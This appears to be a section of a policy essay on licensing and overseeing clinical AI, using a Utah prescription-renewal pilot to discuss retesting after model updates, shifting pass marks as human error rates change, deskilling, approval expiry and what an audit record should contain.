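Junior doctors learn from correction, but an AI may repeat a mistake until its developer changes it, and supervisors then have to establish again whether they can trust it. An AI may also fail on cases that its supervisors would expect any junior doctor to get right. An AI could take on a whole state's patients the day after it is licensed, whereas a newly trained doctor treats only as many as one person can. A licence for software should therefore limit the number of patients as well as the tasks.

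Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, like the flexibility of licensing but doubt that it is enough on its own, because someone would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before release. They also ask who would be liable for the model's errors and whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and hospital liable for riskier functions, and the developer liable for less risky ones that the AI performs more independently.

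A hospital can test an AI on the same 5,000 cases before and after each change in its training, which nobody can do with a junior doctor. If the hospital releases the AI in stages modelled on medical training, it should still run these larger tests.

### When to reset the mark

A new version of the AI doesn't change how much harm is acceptable, so the mark can stay the same, but the hospital needs new evidence that the AI meets it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so would remove some of the 8.7 needless referrals in every 100 requests, but it might also turn some of the 19.3 justified ones into renewals. Doctors should again review such renewals in advance, as in Phase 1. Utah's contract allows for regular updates but doesn't state that any would restart a phase.

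An AI that runs on another company's model can also change without its vendor's involvement. The FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. A hospital's contract could require notice of any update and the right to keep the old version until the new one has passed.

If the cases change, the hospital needs a new pass mark as well as a new test. Doctronic hopes to add some diabetes drugs that it left out at first. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

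The hospital should also tighten a pass mark based on human error rates if people improve. If better software cuts the pharmacists' error rate from 6% to 2%, replacing them with an AI that errs in 3% of cases would now make care worse. But the hospital shouldn't loosen the mark if its pharmacists get worse, because the AI may have caused the decline.

Suppose that after five years of working with the AI, pharmacists err in 9% of cases when tested without it. An AI whose error rate had risen to 8% would still make fewer errors than they do, but more than pharmacists made five years earlier. Bressman, in the Penn LDI interview, lists "deskilling or never-skilling" among the risks, meaning that clinicians lose a skill or never learn it. Once nearly everyone uses AI, the few who don't may also be too unusual to serve as a reference group.

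The hospital can prepare by keeping the original test prescriptions and the pharmacists' answers to them. It can also have some pharmacists regularly work without the AI. This preserves a human baseline and ensures that someone can take over when a stopping rule pauses the system. But the old prescriptions will go out of date as drugs change, and eventually the hospital will have to base the mark on harm to patients instead of a comparison with people.

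Some of these changes happen too gradually to prompt a review, so the approval should expire on a fixed date. The managers would then have to justify continuing to use the AI, even if no critic had argued for stopping.

### What the written record must contain

Someone who thinks the hospital made the wrong decision needs enough detail to show where it went wrong.

| What to record | What an outsider could then challenge |
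|---|---|
| The AI's version, settings and permitted tasks | Evidence from another version or an easier task |
| The reference group, its tools and each person's error rate | A baseline that makes people look worse than they are |
| Panel members' interests, first and final estimates, and dissents | A mark that the vendor or one senior member shaped |
| The mark, margin and severity weights, with dates and reasons | A mark that someone changed after seeing the results |
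| The test cases, reference answers and disputes about them | Wrong reference answers or leaked cases |
| Every attempt at the test | A pass that came from repeated tries |
| Numbers of misses, false alarms and abstentions for each patient group | An average that hides harm |
| The rules for advancing, pausing and stopping, and any exceptions | A move to the next stage that broke the rules |
| Incidents, near misses and later changes | An approval that has outlived its evidence |

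Near misses are easy to leave out because no patient was hurt. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, notes that clinical AI has no standard way of reporting them.

The record should give counts as well as percentages. An agreement rate of 91% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94% if it comes from 180 cases, but 79% to 97% if it comes from 45. If privacy or test security prevents the hospital from publishing the cases, it can let an independent examiner inspect them.

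The record should also name someone outside the project who can hear a challenge and suspend the AI, and it should set a deadline for their answer. Utah's medical board had the expertise to challenge the Doctronic pilot, but it has only an advisory role and learned of the pilot after it launched.
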